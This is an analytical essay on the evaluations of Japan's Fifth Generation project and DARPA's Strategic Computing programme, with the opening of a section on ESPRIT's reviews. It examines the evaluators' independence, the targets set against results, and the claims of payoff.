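Bibel called the accountant's checklist "rather meaningless" for basic research on this scale. He had a point, because researchers who learn halfway through that they chose a target badly should abandon it, and they would lose marks on a checklist for doing so. But he applied this principle inconsistently, since he listed the project's hardware speed target among its achievements. An evaluator who counts the targets a project reached and dismisses the ones it dropped will find that almost any project attained its goals.

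He argued against the journalist that technical reviewers should not concern themselves with public expectations, and that in this case those expectations were exaggerated. The first report on the project had included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, he wrote, and the public mistook it for the final targets. But the planners' own research plan of March 1982 listed numerical goals for speech recognition and machine translation as overall objectives, so readers who took these for targets read it correctly.

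Bibel argued against the economist that basic research takes many more years to have an economic effect. This is his best argument, and Britain's auditors had the same difficulty with Alvey in 1988. It justifies evaluating the project again later, but Bibel went on to predict that the long-run impact "might (and probably will)" turn out to be enormous. He gave no date for this, so later disappointing results could not disprove the prediction.

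Bibel was right to ask about additionality, the difference the project made, but his answer was weak. He listed changes since 1982 and said little about what would have happened without the project. He called MCC, ESPRIT and Alvey direct consequences of it, although Europe had older reasons to act. He also claimed that logic speeds up software production "by orders of magnitude", based on how much parallel software ICOT had written in about two and a half years. No team had written the same programs by another method, so he had no basis for comparison.

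He considered whether general-purpose parallel computers would have served as well as ICOT's special ones. He thought nobody could yet answer this fully, and that ordinary machines might well be improving too fast for special ones to be worthwhile for now. But he was convinced that machines dedicated to one style of programming, especially logic programming, would eventually be crucial.

Bibel admitted that readers might think him biased. He had discussed the underlying vision with Fuchi in 1979, two years before Japan announced the project, and had lectured at its first conference. When he visited in 1990, ICOT was settling its plans for the last stage, and he encouraged it to emphasise automated theorem proving. Two years later he cited ICOT's theorem prover as evidence of how efficient its language was, so he was partly judging the results of his own advice. He asked what was wrong with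 sharing a vision in science. Colleagues can reasonably do so, but an evaluator who wants to estimate what a different approach would have achieved has to take seriously the possibility that logic programming was the wrong choice, and Bibel had believed in it for thirteen years.

### The ministry's committee

MITI's committee for the development of basic computer technology carried out the official evaluation. It began work in November 1991 and issued an interim report in June 1992, the month of the workshop. Its working group on academic and technical questions published the committee's *Fifth Generation Computer Project Final Evaluation Report* on 30 March 1993, the day before the project and Japan's financial year ended.

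The working group's report did not list its members, but ICOT had invited several of the evaluators to the workshop and named them in its guide. The committee's chairman was Hidehiko Tanaka of the University of Tokyo. According to Tick, a Professor Tanaka of that university had a close research relationship with ICOT throughout the ten years, working on the design of parallel machines and languages for inference. Of the six working group members ICOT named, two came from the telephone company NTT, one from the government's Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL), and three from universities. ICOT counted both NTT and ETL among the participants in the project.

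At least two of the seven evaluators had helped to plan the project, and a third had probably helped to design the hardware. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists Hidehiko Tanaka on the 1980 subcommittee on computer architecture. JIPDEC was the state-backed association that did the early planning. Hozumi Tanaka, who later joined the working group, sat on the subcommittee on basic theory, which Fuchi chaired. Atsuhiro Goto, one of the two NTT members, appears to be the A. Goto with whom Tick designed memory caches for ICOT's type of parallel machine.

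It was reasonable to include some insiders on the committee, because Japan had few experts in this kind of computing who had not worked with ICOT, and a committee of complete outsiders might have understood little of what it saw. A committee made up mostly of insiders is harder to defend, because MITI could have added a sceptic from another branch of computer science or a manager from a firm that sold ordinary parallel machines.

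The interim report had dealt with social and policy questions. The committee concluded that the project had made its intended international contribution, because it had become a centre for research exchange in its field and shared its results widely. It recommended moving the software onto existing computers and continuing research on the basis of knowledge processing. The technical evaluation was deferred to the final report because, according to the working group, the prototype had improved considerably after June 1992.

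That verdict was almost entirely favourable. The parallel machines performed more than 150 million logical inferences per second (MLIPS), where an inference is one step of reasoning from given statements to a conclusion. The working group wrote that this was the fastest in the world, about a hundred times the speed of a large general-purpose computer, and far above the original target of 100 MLIPS. ICOT's theorem prover had also solved part of an open problem in algebra. An experimental legal system could answer some questions from the Japanese bar examination, and programmers had finished a complex circuit simulator in about three person-months, less than a tenth of the usual effort. The working group concluded that the project had largely met the hopes of 1982 and had shown what a Japanese national project could be. In support, it quoted Gilles Kahn of the French institute INRIA, one of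 the ten speakers at the workshop, on how European researchers had come to know their Japanese colleagues in person.

The headline speed is a peak figure. The fastest machine had 512 processors and reached 156 MLIPS, and another with 256 processors reached 153. In the technical appendix, the working group estimated overall performance from a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 inferences per second for each processor. Multiplying 512 by 300,000, or 256 by 600,000, gives 153.6 million, so the headline speed is roughly what the machines would reach if every processor were fully busy all the time.

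Some real programs came close to the ideal speed-up, and others fell well short. For some problems, 512 processors worked nearly 500 times as fast as one. With 256 processors, the theorem prover ran more than 200 times as fast, the circuit simulator 166 times, and a program for laying out the wiring on chips 92 times, a little over a third of the ideal. The working group reported all these figures openly. They are respectable results for 1993, when programming hundreds of processors at once was hard.

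The project originally aimed to produce computers that could understand speech and images, but the working group admitted that the project had not got as far as building such interfaces. Researchers had found that these interfaces would need an enormous store of background knowledge. From the project's middle years they concentrated on natural language and on ways of representing knowledge, and relied on others, including the Cyc project at MCC, to collect the knowledge itself. The working group also wrote that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical systems.

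The working group mentioned the project's cost, about ¥54 billion over 11 years, only in its introduction. It considered whether the technology worked and was better than older technology, but not whether the results justified the cost or whether Japan could have got them for less.

### Checking the targets against the plan of 1982

The working group said that the original target was 100 MLIPS, and both Bibel and Warren used the same figure. The plan itself reads differently. In JIPDEC's *Fifth Generation Computer Research and Development Plan* (1982), the planners aimed for a maximum of 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second, or 100 to 1,000 MLIPS. Set against the two ends of that range, the result of 150 MLIPS looks like this:

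150 / 100 = 1.5, or 150 per cent of the lower bound

150 / 1,000 = 0.15, or 15 per cent of the upper bound

The planners' wording is loose, and a result of 150 MLIPS falls within their range, so the project can reasonably be said to have met its target. The working group's claim that the project greatly exceeded the target is unreasonable because it omits the upper figure. ICOT may have had good reasons to settle on 100 MLIPS once the work was under way, but that would make 100 a later target, not the original one. Fuchi, Uchida and Yoshihisa Ogawa all sat on the committee behind the 1982 plan, and ten years later they were the chairman and two vice-chairmen of the evaluation workshop.

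The plan also provides a baseline for how much the rest of the industry improved. The planners estimated that ordinary computers of their day ran at 10,000 to 100,000 inferences per second, or 0.01 to 0.1 MLIPS. If ICOT's machine was about a hundred times as fast as a large general-purpose computer in 1993, then the general-purpose computer ran at about 1.5 MLIPS, 15 to 150 times the planners' figure. ICOT's machine was at least 1,500 times as fast as the planners' estimate for computers of 1982.

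Ordinary computers also needed fewer instructions per inference than the planners had assumed. The planners had expected 100 to 1,000, but the working group estimated that 150 million logical inferences per second (MLIPS) was equivalent to about 6 billion instructions per second on a conventional machine, or 40 instructions per inference. Ordinary computers had therefore become both faster and more efficient at the work ICOT's machines specialised in, presumably because programmers had learned to compile logic programs better. These figures from the official evaluation support Warren's criticism of the hardware more than the working group's conclusions do.

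Hardware speed was one of many numbers in the plan. Several of the others fared worse, or disappeared.

| Target in the 1982 plan | What the working group reported in 1993 |
|---|---|
| A machine with about 1,000 processors | More than 1,000 processors spread over five machines; the largest had 512 |
| A knowledge store of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, searchable within seconds | Goal met, because the parallel machines had a file system; no capacity given |
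| Speech recognition with a 50,000-word vocabulary and 95 per cent of words correct | No speech interface built |
| Machine translation with 90 per cent accuracy, at 30 per cent or less of the human cost | No translation system among the main applications |
| Software productivity at least ten times higher | Less than a tenth of the usual effort for the circuit simulator, about half for a plant-control system |

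The working group did not explain how it had estimated the usual effort for a simulator, so the tenfold gain in the last row rests on an unexplained estimate. For the plant-control system it had a proper baseline, because programmers had earlier written the same system by hand. ICOT's program generator cut total effort by about half and reduced debugging time to a twelfth. One program proves little, but this is the only before-and-after comparison of programming effort in the report. The gain was useful but well below what the planners had hoped for.

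Bibel's objection to the accountant applies here to some extent. Dropping speech recognition was probably right, since the researchers had learned why it was harder than they had thought, and they also added work on genetics and law that was not in the original plan. But an evaluator can still list the abandoned targets and explain them, as the working group partly did. Readers can then judge whether the project narrowed its aims sensibly or merely redefined success.

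### The press and the economists

Journalists reached the opposite verdict to the committee's. Warren blamed the first announcement for raising hopes that the project could never have met, which made it hard for the media to see it as a success. Tick thought the press cared mainly about the special-purpose machines, perhaps the key point on which the project would be judged. The unfavourable view has lasted. One heading in *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, a retrospective in the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, reads "Ultimately Ignored Domestically and Abroad".

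The newspaper's claim that the project was ignored is fair for computer buyers, as Bibel had conceded when he put its economic impact close to zero. It is not fair for researchers, since ICOT had foreign visitors throughout the project and 21 foreign guests at its workshop. The newspaper is also unreliable on some details. It reports that thousands of researchers joined the project, while *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives around 100 young engineers.

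Some Japanese computer scientists also questioned whether the project had been AI research. In May 1996 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a series on the project's results and remaining problems that included *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* The question made sense, because ICOT's most praised products were a programming language and an operating system.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that critics had judged the project by the wrong test. They wrote that it had never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive, so its lack of commercial results was not a failure. Its main objective, in their view, was to do publicly funded basic research for the benefit of the international community. They assessed this on three criteria: the project's effect on academic research, its international spillovers, and whether it had overcome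 the externalities of high-technology research, such as spillovers that discourage firms from funding it. They found that the project had fulfilled its objective.

Nakamura and Shibuya were not independent of MITI. They first published the study in 1995, in a series from the ministry's own research institute. Their central claim, that industrial competitiveness was never a goal, may still be right, but this connection is a reason to check it against what the planners wrote before the project began.

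Nakamura and Shibuya reached their verdict by treating international contribution as the project's main aim and leaving out its commercial aim, but the founding documents include a commercial aim. In their 1981 report, the planners wrote that the project would "help our computer industry foster more creative technology" and give Japan bargaining power. They wanted an information industry that would help the country meet international competition as well as contribute to the rest of the world. JIPDEC presented the 1982 plan as concerning computers that should be in practical use in the 1990s. International contribution was also an aim from the start, and the planners may well have cared about it more than MITI usually did.

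They also claimed that the project had weaned its research off public funds, whereas most government-funded projects wither when the money stops. But MITI kept paying for a follow-on project until March 1995, and the study first appeared that same year, so they could hardly have observed how the research fared without support.

Both men then worked with the economist Hiroyuki Odagiri on *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya, 1997), which asked whether the usual reasons for research consortia applied to the project. One such reason is that companies can combine their different strengths. The authors thought this might have mattered less at ICOT than in earlier Japanese consortia, such as the one for chip technology. A temporary institute staffed by researchers on loan from companies did suit Japan, where people rarely changed employers and so rarely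 carried knowledge from one company to another. In the authors' view, the project's most important result was that it helped the knowledge it created spread to others.

This fits well with what Tick had seen first-hand, and it describes what the project added more specifically than Bibel's list of changes does. If the main benefit came from bringing together, for a few years, engineers who seldom moved between firms, a country with a more mobile workforce would gain less from copying ICOT, and Japan would gain less as its own labour market loosened. To establish the spillovers, one would want to know whether people who never worked with ICOT used its results.

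The 1997 authors ended by questioning whether the project could serve as a model for future ones. Four years earlier, the ministry's working group had written that it could. Two of the three authors came from the ministry's side, so their connections would not have encouraged the more cautious conclusion.

MITI later included the period in an official history of its policies from 1980 to 2000. According to Kawamura and Takeda's *Outline of Trade and Industry Policy 1980–2000: Machinery and Information Industry Policy* (2014), the history's twelve volumes combine a factual record with analysis and evaluation. Kawamura and Takeda wrote this short version because few people would read the whole history. They intended it for officials who design and evaluate policy, but it appeared more than twenty years after the Fifth Generation project ended.

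### What the ministry did with the findings

The evaluations probably had their clearest effect on the software. Speakers at the workshop had asked ICOT to make its programs run on ordinary computers and to support them, and the committee made a similar recommendation. A two-year project to do this began in April 1993. Bibel had suggested keeping ICOT open for perhaps five more years, so the ministry granted part of what its guests wanted. It is uncertain how much the guests influenced the ministry, because Shapiro noted that some of his suggestions matched ICOT's existing plans, and the ministry had decided to distribute the software free of charge before he spoke.

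Japan decided what should follow the Fifth Generation without waiting for any evaluation. *The Merits and Faults of Fifth Generation Computer Research*, written by the South Korean policy researcher Hwang Hye-ran in 1992, the year the project was due to end, reports that a founding committee for the next national programme, Real World Computing, met on 19 and 20 May 1992 to discuss research for the following ten years. The meeting took place two weeks before the workshop and ten months before the final report. British ministers had also decided what would follow Alvey before its evaluators finished, but they chose to spend less, while Japan went straight on to another ten-year programme.

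In March 1997 the planning association, JIPDEC, published its *Survey on How Japan Should Conduct Information Technology Research and Development*. Shigeki Goto, a member of the 1993 working group who had since moved from NTT to Waseda University, chaired the committee that examined how state research in the field should be organised. Nine of its ten other members worked for computer manufacturers that had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, and Uchida, the vice-chairman of the 1992 workshop, ran the secretariat.

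## Strategic Computing: critics during the programme and a history after it, 1985 to 2002

Japan's ministry appointed a committee to judge the Fifth Generation project, though several of its members had helped plan the work. DARPA ran Strategic Computing in the United States from 1983 to 1993, and there is no known evaluation of the whole programme by DARPA, the Defense Department, Congress or the congressional auditors. The fullest judgement of the programme is a history that Alex Roland and Philip Shiman of Duke University began under a DARPA contract and Roland finished without DARPA funding.

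### What the government examined

In *Strategic Computing: DARPA and the Quest for Machine Intelligence* (2002), Roland and Shiman write that the programme ended on 30 June 1993 and that only the accountants noticed. Congress never asked for an account of what it had funded.

The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had published the closest thing to an official judgement a month earlier. Critics had complained that DARPA favoured two computer makers, Intel and Thinking Machines. The auditors concluded that DARPA had put too much emphasis on hardware while software was still too primitive to make the new machines useful. They also found that DARPA had not been involved in any major purchase of new machines from the two firms' rivals. But the audit covered the high-performance computing programme, into which DARPA had by then moved much of the Strategic Computing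 work, so it doesn't settle whether Strategic Computing had done what DARPA promised in 1983.

Even the programme's cost was uncertain. Roland and Shiman never found an accounting of it, so in 1998 Roland filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act. He received two undated lists of payments, one for $41.8 million and one for $958.6 million, or $1,000.4 million together. The lists did not show whether DARPA had spent these sums or only committed them. Money for secret projects had also passed in and out of the programme's budget, and a former DARPA manager could only estimate that the amounts going in and out were roughly equal.

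DARPA described its progress in annual reports and in testimony to Congress. But according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020), neither mentioned the programme after 1988, five years before it ended. The reports therefore cover only the years when DARPA was still promoting the programme.

### Two tests in one plan

The programme's founders never agreed on what would count as success, so an evaluator in 1993 would have had to choose between two ideas of it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to build a broad base of technology in chips, computer design and artificial intelligence, from which uses would follow. He thought that nobody could specify the results of real research in advance, and liked to compare it to the Lewis and Clark expedition, which would not have been needed if the explorers had known what they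 would find.

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress and wanted the support of the armed services, so he insisted on particular military products with dates attached. DARPA's October 1983 plan included a diagram of each man's approach. Kahn's was a pyramid, with chips and research facilities near the bottom, artificial intelligence above them, then three military applications, and "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" at the top. Cooper's was a time line running to 1993. Roland and Shiman consider the two diagrams incompatible, because the programme could succeed by Kahn's test without any of the three applications, as long as the underlying fields advanced, but not by Cooper's.

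The Defense Department's outside advisers sided with Cooper. In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a task force under the biologist Joshua Lederberg called DARPA "absolutely right" to use the three applications both to force the technology forward and to measure it. Cooper and his superior had funded the study partly to win over the armed services, so its endorsement is not surprising. But the task force acknowledged that its members could not agree on when the applications might work. To show how far the technology had to go, it compared a laboratory demonstration, which might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, with a life-or-death military system, which would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second.

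Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, dissented in an appendix. He feared that DARPA would waste "a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. The task force asked DARPA to set up procedures for evaluating proposed applications, but its main recommendations did not include evaluating the results.

An assessment in Communications of the ACM in July 1985 also called the plan sound but its schedule too tight. Severo Ornstein, who had worked with Kahn on the bid to build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was harsher. Salisbury quotes a 1984 article in which Ornstein and his co-authors attributed the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a habit of exaggerating in scientific proposals. Ornstein belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose members also objected to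 the programme because they did not want computers to make decisions about killing. On that view, a working autonomous weapon would have been the worst result, whichever of the two tests it passed.

The critics were right to fault the schedule, because DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research that was supposed to supply them. For the autonomous vehicle, it even hired the builder first, and some of the researchers who were to supply the vision software did not have contracts until a year or more later.

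### The autonomous land vehicle

The 1983 plan described an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, examine a target and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Ordinary computers managed 30 to 40 million, so the vehicle needed a machine at least 250 times as fast that was small enough to fit inside it. To set the intermediate milestones, Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked leading vision researchers what they could deliver and when, then "sort of added twenty percent" to their answers. When they objected, he settled on targets between their figures and his.

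Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle and passed its tests. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of fairly straight road at about 3.5 kilometres an hour. DARPA allowed it to drive without its camera for a quarter of the distance, but it used the camera for 86 per cent. In November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour in a test that required 10, and steered around plastic dustbins placed in the road.

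The vehicle got through these tests partly because the engineers tailored it to them. The University of Maryland supplied its road-following programs. The first worked in the laboratory, but on a real road it sometimes calculated that the road folded back under itself. The next relied on the ground being perfectly flat. A third handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. Martin's engineers had to prepare for a demonstration or a preview of one every few months, and increasingly worked only on what the next one required. One supplier's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a car park.

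Ehud Shapiro made a similar complaint about ICOT's applications in Japan, whose builders had chosen the tests themselves. DARPA set the tests for its contractor, which looks more rigorous, but engineers can still pass a test announced in advance, on a known stretch of road, without achieving the general ability it is supposed to indicate.

DARPA itself then decided that the vehicle had failed. The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University called it "too much demo-driven" and said that Martin was shopping for existing techniques to get through each demonstration. His criticism had merit, but he also had an interest in the outcome because his university was developing its own vehicle with money from the same programme. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The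 army, the intended user, had no requirement for robotic vehicles, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white.

### The Pilot's Associate

The second application was a "virtual crew member" for a fighter aircraft. Five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot, partly by speech. According to a Good Science Project study of the three applications, DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft in 1986. Both companies agreed to pay half of the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding to build the air force's next fighter. They might therefore have done some of this work without DARPA, but nobody seems to have examined how much.

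In March 1988 Lockheed's system handled a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed and advised the simulated pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, six times too slow to use. The developers had expected this and were relying on faster computers to close the gap. In its 1983 plan, DARPA had forecast that expert systems would run five times faster than real time by 1993, which would have required a thirtyfold speedup in five years.

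A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, but by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not reach a cockpit. It was too slow, and its programs could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where those manoeuvres would put the aircraft.

Two air force officers who managed the work, Carl Lizza and Sheila Banks, wrote in 1991 that the project was meant to pull technology forward, and that in trying to build it they had found many gaps for researchers to fill. The Good Science Project accepts this and concludes that the project largely served its purpose.

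This is too generous, because any failed project will reveal gaps, whether it pulled research forward or was simply too difficult. The test is whether researchers then worked on those gaps because the project had exposed them. The Good Science Project also reports that the managers of the Pilot's Associate had no authority over the DARPA managers who funded the research they depended on. This made it less likely that the project's needs would change what the researchers did.

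### Naval battle management

The third application became several projects, and the one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor was the clearest success. Its developers put a test system in a room near the operations centre in 1985 and 1986 and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Naval officers used it and told the developers what was wrong. By 1987, according to the Good Science Project, the system could cut planning tasks that had taken 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. The first program, which monitored the fleet's ships, went into service while others were still being tested. A related system went to sea in 1986, and the navy judged it useful although it could not yet keep up with events.

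The navy's decision to use these systems is better evidence that they worked than a staged demonstration. The tenfold saving in time is harder to interpret because it is relative to staff officers working by hand, and an ordinary planning program in the mid-1980s might have saved many of the same hours. The system for ships also continued work that researchers at Carnegie Mellon had begun in the 1970s, so Strategic Computing deserves only part of the credit.

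Roland and Shiman drew the lesson that an application needs a committed customer. The navy helped pay for its systems and shaped them, while the army ignored its vehicle. But the air force was as keen as the navy, and its Pilot's Associate still never flew in service. The difficulty of the task also mattered, because planning from a database of ships is easier for a computer than driving by sight or interpreting a dogfight.

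### A history that DARPA commissioned and then dropped

Roland and Shiman's history began with an approach from DARPA's side in March 1992, while the programme was still running. Stephen Squires, who then headed the sponsoring office, wanted the historians to rely mainly on what he and his colleagues told them, and to tell the story from their point of view. Roland and Shiman wanted to check those accounts against other evidence. Duke University then spent months arguing with DARPA's agents over whether the historians owed their best effort or a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. Under a second contract, in 1995, the historians could publish nothing without approval.

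Squires's successor, Howard Frank, decided to cancel the history project. In Roland's account, Frank thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Frank relented, then withdrew the money again. Roland and his university covered the shortfall, and MIT Press published the book.

Frank's reasoning would rule out any evaluation that an agency pays for. The funders of Alvey faced the same problem and hired university researchers, whose unflattering conclusions were published in full. DARPA's withdrawal probably helped the book somewhat, because nobody could then require the historians to produce an acceptable text, but it also left them without the money to finish the work as planned.

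Roland and Shiman had better access than an outsider would have had, though less than DARPA had promised them. They got more and better documents from the garages, attics and basements of former staff than from the agency. *ARPA and SCI*, a review essay, quotes the book's note on sources, which says that they asked people who had worked on the programme whether any of its documents could be taken at face value, and that these people could not think of one. They thought every document distorted reality in pursuit of some greater good. This is a good reason to treat the annual reports with caution, and the book with some caution too, because it draws partly on the same documents and people.

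### Eight ways of managing one programme

In their book, Roland and Shiman judge the programme mainly by what they call *connection*. DARPA aimed to advance a whole field at once, so that better chips would make possible better computers, which would run better AI, which would run the military applications. The historians looked for connection at three levels: between the people doing the research and development, between the components they produced, and between the finished technology and its users. The test is fair because DARPA chose the aim itself. It is also demanding, because a programme could produce many useful results without connecting them.

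They counted at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme.

| Source of the scheme | Main idea |
|---|---|
| DARPA's own tradition | Take large risks for large gains, and accept that most projects will fail |
| Robert Kahn | Follow the research where it leads |
| Robert Cooper | Let military applications with fixed dates pull the research along |
| Lynn Conway, who rewrote the plan in 1983 | Combine Kahn's and Cooper's approaches through careful procedures |
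| Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research | Make one contractor in each field responsible for combining the work of the others |
| Saul Amarel, head of the computing office from 1985 | Merge DARPA's research and applications offices and regroup the projects |
| Jack Schwartz, his successor from 1987 | "Ride the wave" by backing fields that are moving and dropping those that are not |
| Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer design | Start small, and spend more as a project shows that it works on a larger scale |

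None of the schemes lasted long, mainly because the people who devised them left. Cooper, Kahn, Conway and Ohlander had all gone by the end of 1985, when the programme was two years old. Amarel abandoned Ohlander's idea before anyone could see whether it worked. Schwartz then cut spending on expert systems, which all three applications had been designed around. DARPA did not use any single management method long enough for an evaluator to test whether it worked.

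### The historians' verdict

Roland and Shiman concluded that the programme "failed for want of connection". DARPA never achieved the general machine intelligence at the top of the pyramid. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked most promising in 1983, were the greatest disappointments. Researchers could build an expert system for a particular job, but not a general one.

The programme did better by Kahn's test. A DARPA service called MOSIS let university researchers have their own chip designs made. Squires backed computers with very large numbers of processors when others doubted they had a future, and by 1991 two of these machines had broken speed records.

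According to the book, speech recognition also met or exceeded the goals of 1983, but the book's own figures make that hard to confirm. In a draft of the plan, Kahn had promised a system that could understand 10,000 words of connected speech from any speaker, in real time, in an office. By late 1989 one system could recognise 1,000 words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. Another had a vocabulary of 30,000 words, but only after adapting to one person, who had to speak at 30 words a minute. Neither met all of Kahn's conditions. DARPA's manager for speech was then aiming at 5,000 words of spontaneous speech by 1993. That was half the vocabulary Kahn had promised, but spontaneous speech is harder to handle than prepared speech, so the new goal was not simply a lower one.

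In the same pages Roland and Shiman judge that DARPA probably spent the money "as effectively as any government research program", and more effectively than most. They may be right, but they do not compare its results with those of any other programme. They also say their study cannot provide the technical and managerial appraisal that a programme of this size deserves.

They also point out that different groups had expected different things. Many members of Congress had voted for the programme as an answer to Japan, and by that measure it was a great success, because the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. But many other programmes and companies contributed to that lead, and the Japanese project had problems of its own. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" to get the money, although he had concluded that Japan was far behind.

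### Alic's reply

John Alic reviewed the book in Issues in Science and Technology in 2003 and complained that it lacked a concise, plainly stated verdict. His complaint is only half fair, because Roland and Shiman do state their verdict on connection plainly, but they don't explain how it fits with their favourable remark about spending.

Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure. Scientists judge research by citing it and building on it, buyers judge products in the market, and military equipment is tested in the field. Strategic Computing contained some of each, he argued, but not enough of any to allow a straightforward evaluation.

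That is a good reason not to give the programme a single score, but a weak reason not to evaluate it at all. An evaluator could assess its parts separately, using citations for the vision research, sales for the parallel computers and actual use for the naval systems. Alic himself reported that 90 per cent of the computers Thinking Machines built went to federal agencies or defence contractors, so there was little commercial demand for them.

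He also noted that the book does not indicate how much DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work before and after the new money arrived. He rightly called this perhaps the first question that readers interested in policy would ask. Without those figures, nobody can estimate even input additionality, meaning how much the programme added to research spending. If DARPA moved existing projects into the new budget, the billion dollars paid for less new research than it seemed to.

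Alic's last argument was that new military systems take 15 or 20 years to reach the field, and only ten had passed. That was a reason to wait in 2003, but more than 20 years have now passed, and the case for the programme rests partly on what came later. *ARPA and SCI* describes the vehicles of the 1980s as useless in themselves but direct ancestors of the DARPA Grand Challenge, the races that set off the present driverless vehicle industry. Carnegie Mellon did keep improving its vehicles after DARPA cancelled Martin's, but the link from that work to DARPA's decision to hold the races is a guess, which the essay presents only as a possibility.

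The essay also makes an argument that weakens its own praise. It holds that gallium arsenide chips, expert systems and autonomous vehicles failed because the technology was not ready, and that an agency as small as DARPA can seldom change this. If so, the parallel computers may have succeeded because their technology was ready, and somebody would probably have built them anyway. DARPA's contribution would then be that they were built some years sooner, but nobody has estimated how many.

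### The claim that DART repaid the investment

DART, a program for planning the movement of troops and supplies, is supposed to have justified the entire cost of Strategic Computing. It was added after the original three applications, and the American military used it in the Gulf War of 1991. There are at least three versions of this claim, which differ in how much DART is supposed to have repaid.

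| Where the claim appears | What DART's benefits are said to have covered |
|---|---|
| Roland and Shiman | All spending on AI within Strategic Computing |
| *ARPA and SCI*, summarising their book | More than the cost of the whole of Strategic Computing |
| An article by Hedberg from 2002, quoted in *ARPA and SCI* | All of DARPA's investment in AI over 30 years, within a few months |

Roland and Shiman cite Hedberg's article, which attributes the largest version of the claim to Victor Reis, who directed DARPA, the agency that had made the investment, from April 1990 to June 1991. That version covers three decades of DARPA's spending on AI, most of it before Strategic Computing began, so it is not a claim about this programme. Roland and Shiman were careful to write only that DART "is said to have" justified the smaller sum.

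No published calculation seems to support any version of the claim. A proper one would need the cost of moving forces to the Gulf with DART, an estimate of the cost without it, and the amount DARPA had spent. The estimate without DART matters most. If planners would otherwise have worked by hand, the saving could have been very large, but if they would have bought or written a simpler program, DART should be credited only with what it saved beyond that program. *ARPA and SCI* remarks that the claim might equally show how expensive a war is, how badly the military planned its logistics, or how little DARPA had invested in AI.

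Even a sound figure would not show that the other AI research had paid off, because one very profitable project can cover the cost of many worthless ones. That may be a good way to run a research agency, and it is close to DARPA's own tradition, but an evaluator would have to add up the whole portfolio to judge it. DART also shows a weakness of evaluating a programme only against its original goals. Nobody had planned DART in 1983, so such an evaluation would have to ignore what may have been the programme's most valuable result.

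### Goals that change while a programme runs

From 1987 a committee of federal agencies, with Squires as a leading figure, planned what became the High Performance Computing initiative, which aimed to develop very fast computers and networks for large scientific calculations. By March 1990 DARPA was in effect running its work on chips, computer design and research facilities as a separate programme under that heading. President George Bush signed a law for the wider initiative in December 1991. Meanwhile DARPA had drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, which moved "machine intelligence" from its own place in the pyramid into "software". According to Salisbury, DARPA never released the plan.

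Because of this change, Strategic Computing had no endpoint at which anyone had to compare its results with the plan. Its budget line ended in 1993, but many of its projects had already moved elsewhere. The change also makes it hard to attribute results to the programme. Engineers eventually built a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second, which Squires had made his main target, but Roland and Shiman decline to count this as an achievement of Strategic Computing alone because too many others had contributed by then.

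The standard for judging the programme also changed. In 1983 DARPA had wanted fast computers to run programs that reasoned, and Cooper had told Congress that ordinary supercomputers, built for arithmetic, were of little use to the military. By 1990 arithmetic speed had become the goal. This suited the part of the programme that was doing well and left the part that was doing badly without a target.

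DARPA's change of aim was defensible. Computers had become much faster, but the general expert system had still not appeared, and it would have been foolish to keep funding it just because it was in the plan. Kahn had said from the start that researchers must change direction as they learn. The Japanese planners dropped speech recognition for a similar reason, but their 1982 plan remained public and their project had a fixed end, so anyone could compare the results with the original targets. DARPA did not announce its change, and gave Congress no occasion to ask about it.

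An evaluator can deal with changing goals if there is a dated record of what changed, who approved it and on what evidence. The evaluator can then judge each target for the period in which it applied, and each change on what the managers knew at the time. Such a record would have been awkward for DARPA in the late 1980s, when it was competing for a shrinking budget, so keeping one should not be left to the agency's goodwill. Roland and Shiman concluded that Congress should require a post-mortem whenever it pays for a project on this scale.

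## ESPRIT: reviews required by European law, 1985 to the late 1990s

In 1984 the European Community made reviews of ESPRIT a legal requirement, the kind that Roland and Shiman wanted Congress to impose. Outside panels and the Commission's own officials reviewed the programme at least seven times between 1985 and 1997. The law set due dates for the reports but specified little about what evidence they needed.

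### What the law required

The founding decision required a mid-term report and, at the end of the five years, a final one, both addressed to the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 11 April 1988 concerning the European strategic programme* (1988), which launched the second phase, kept this requirement. It called for a report after 30 months, with suggestions for changes, and another after the programme ended. The Commission had to judge results against the objectives in an annex.

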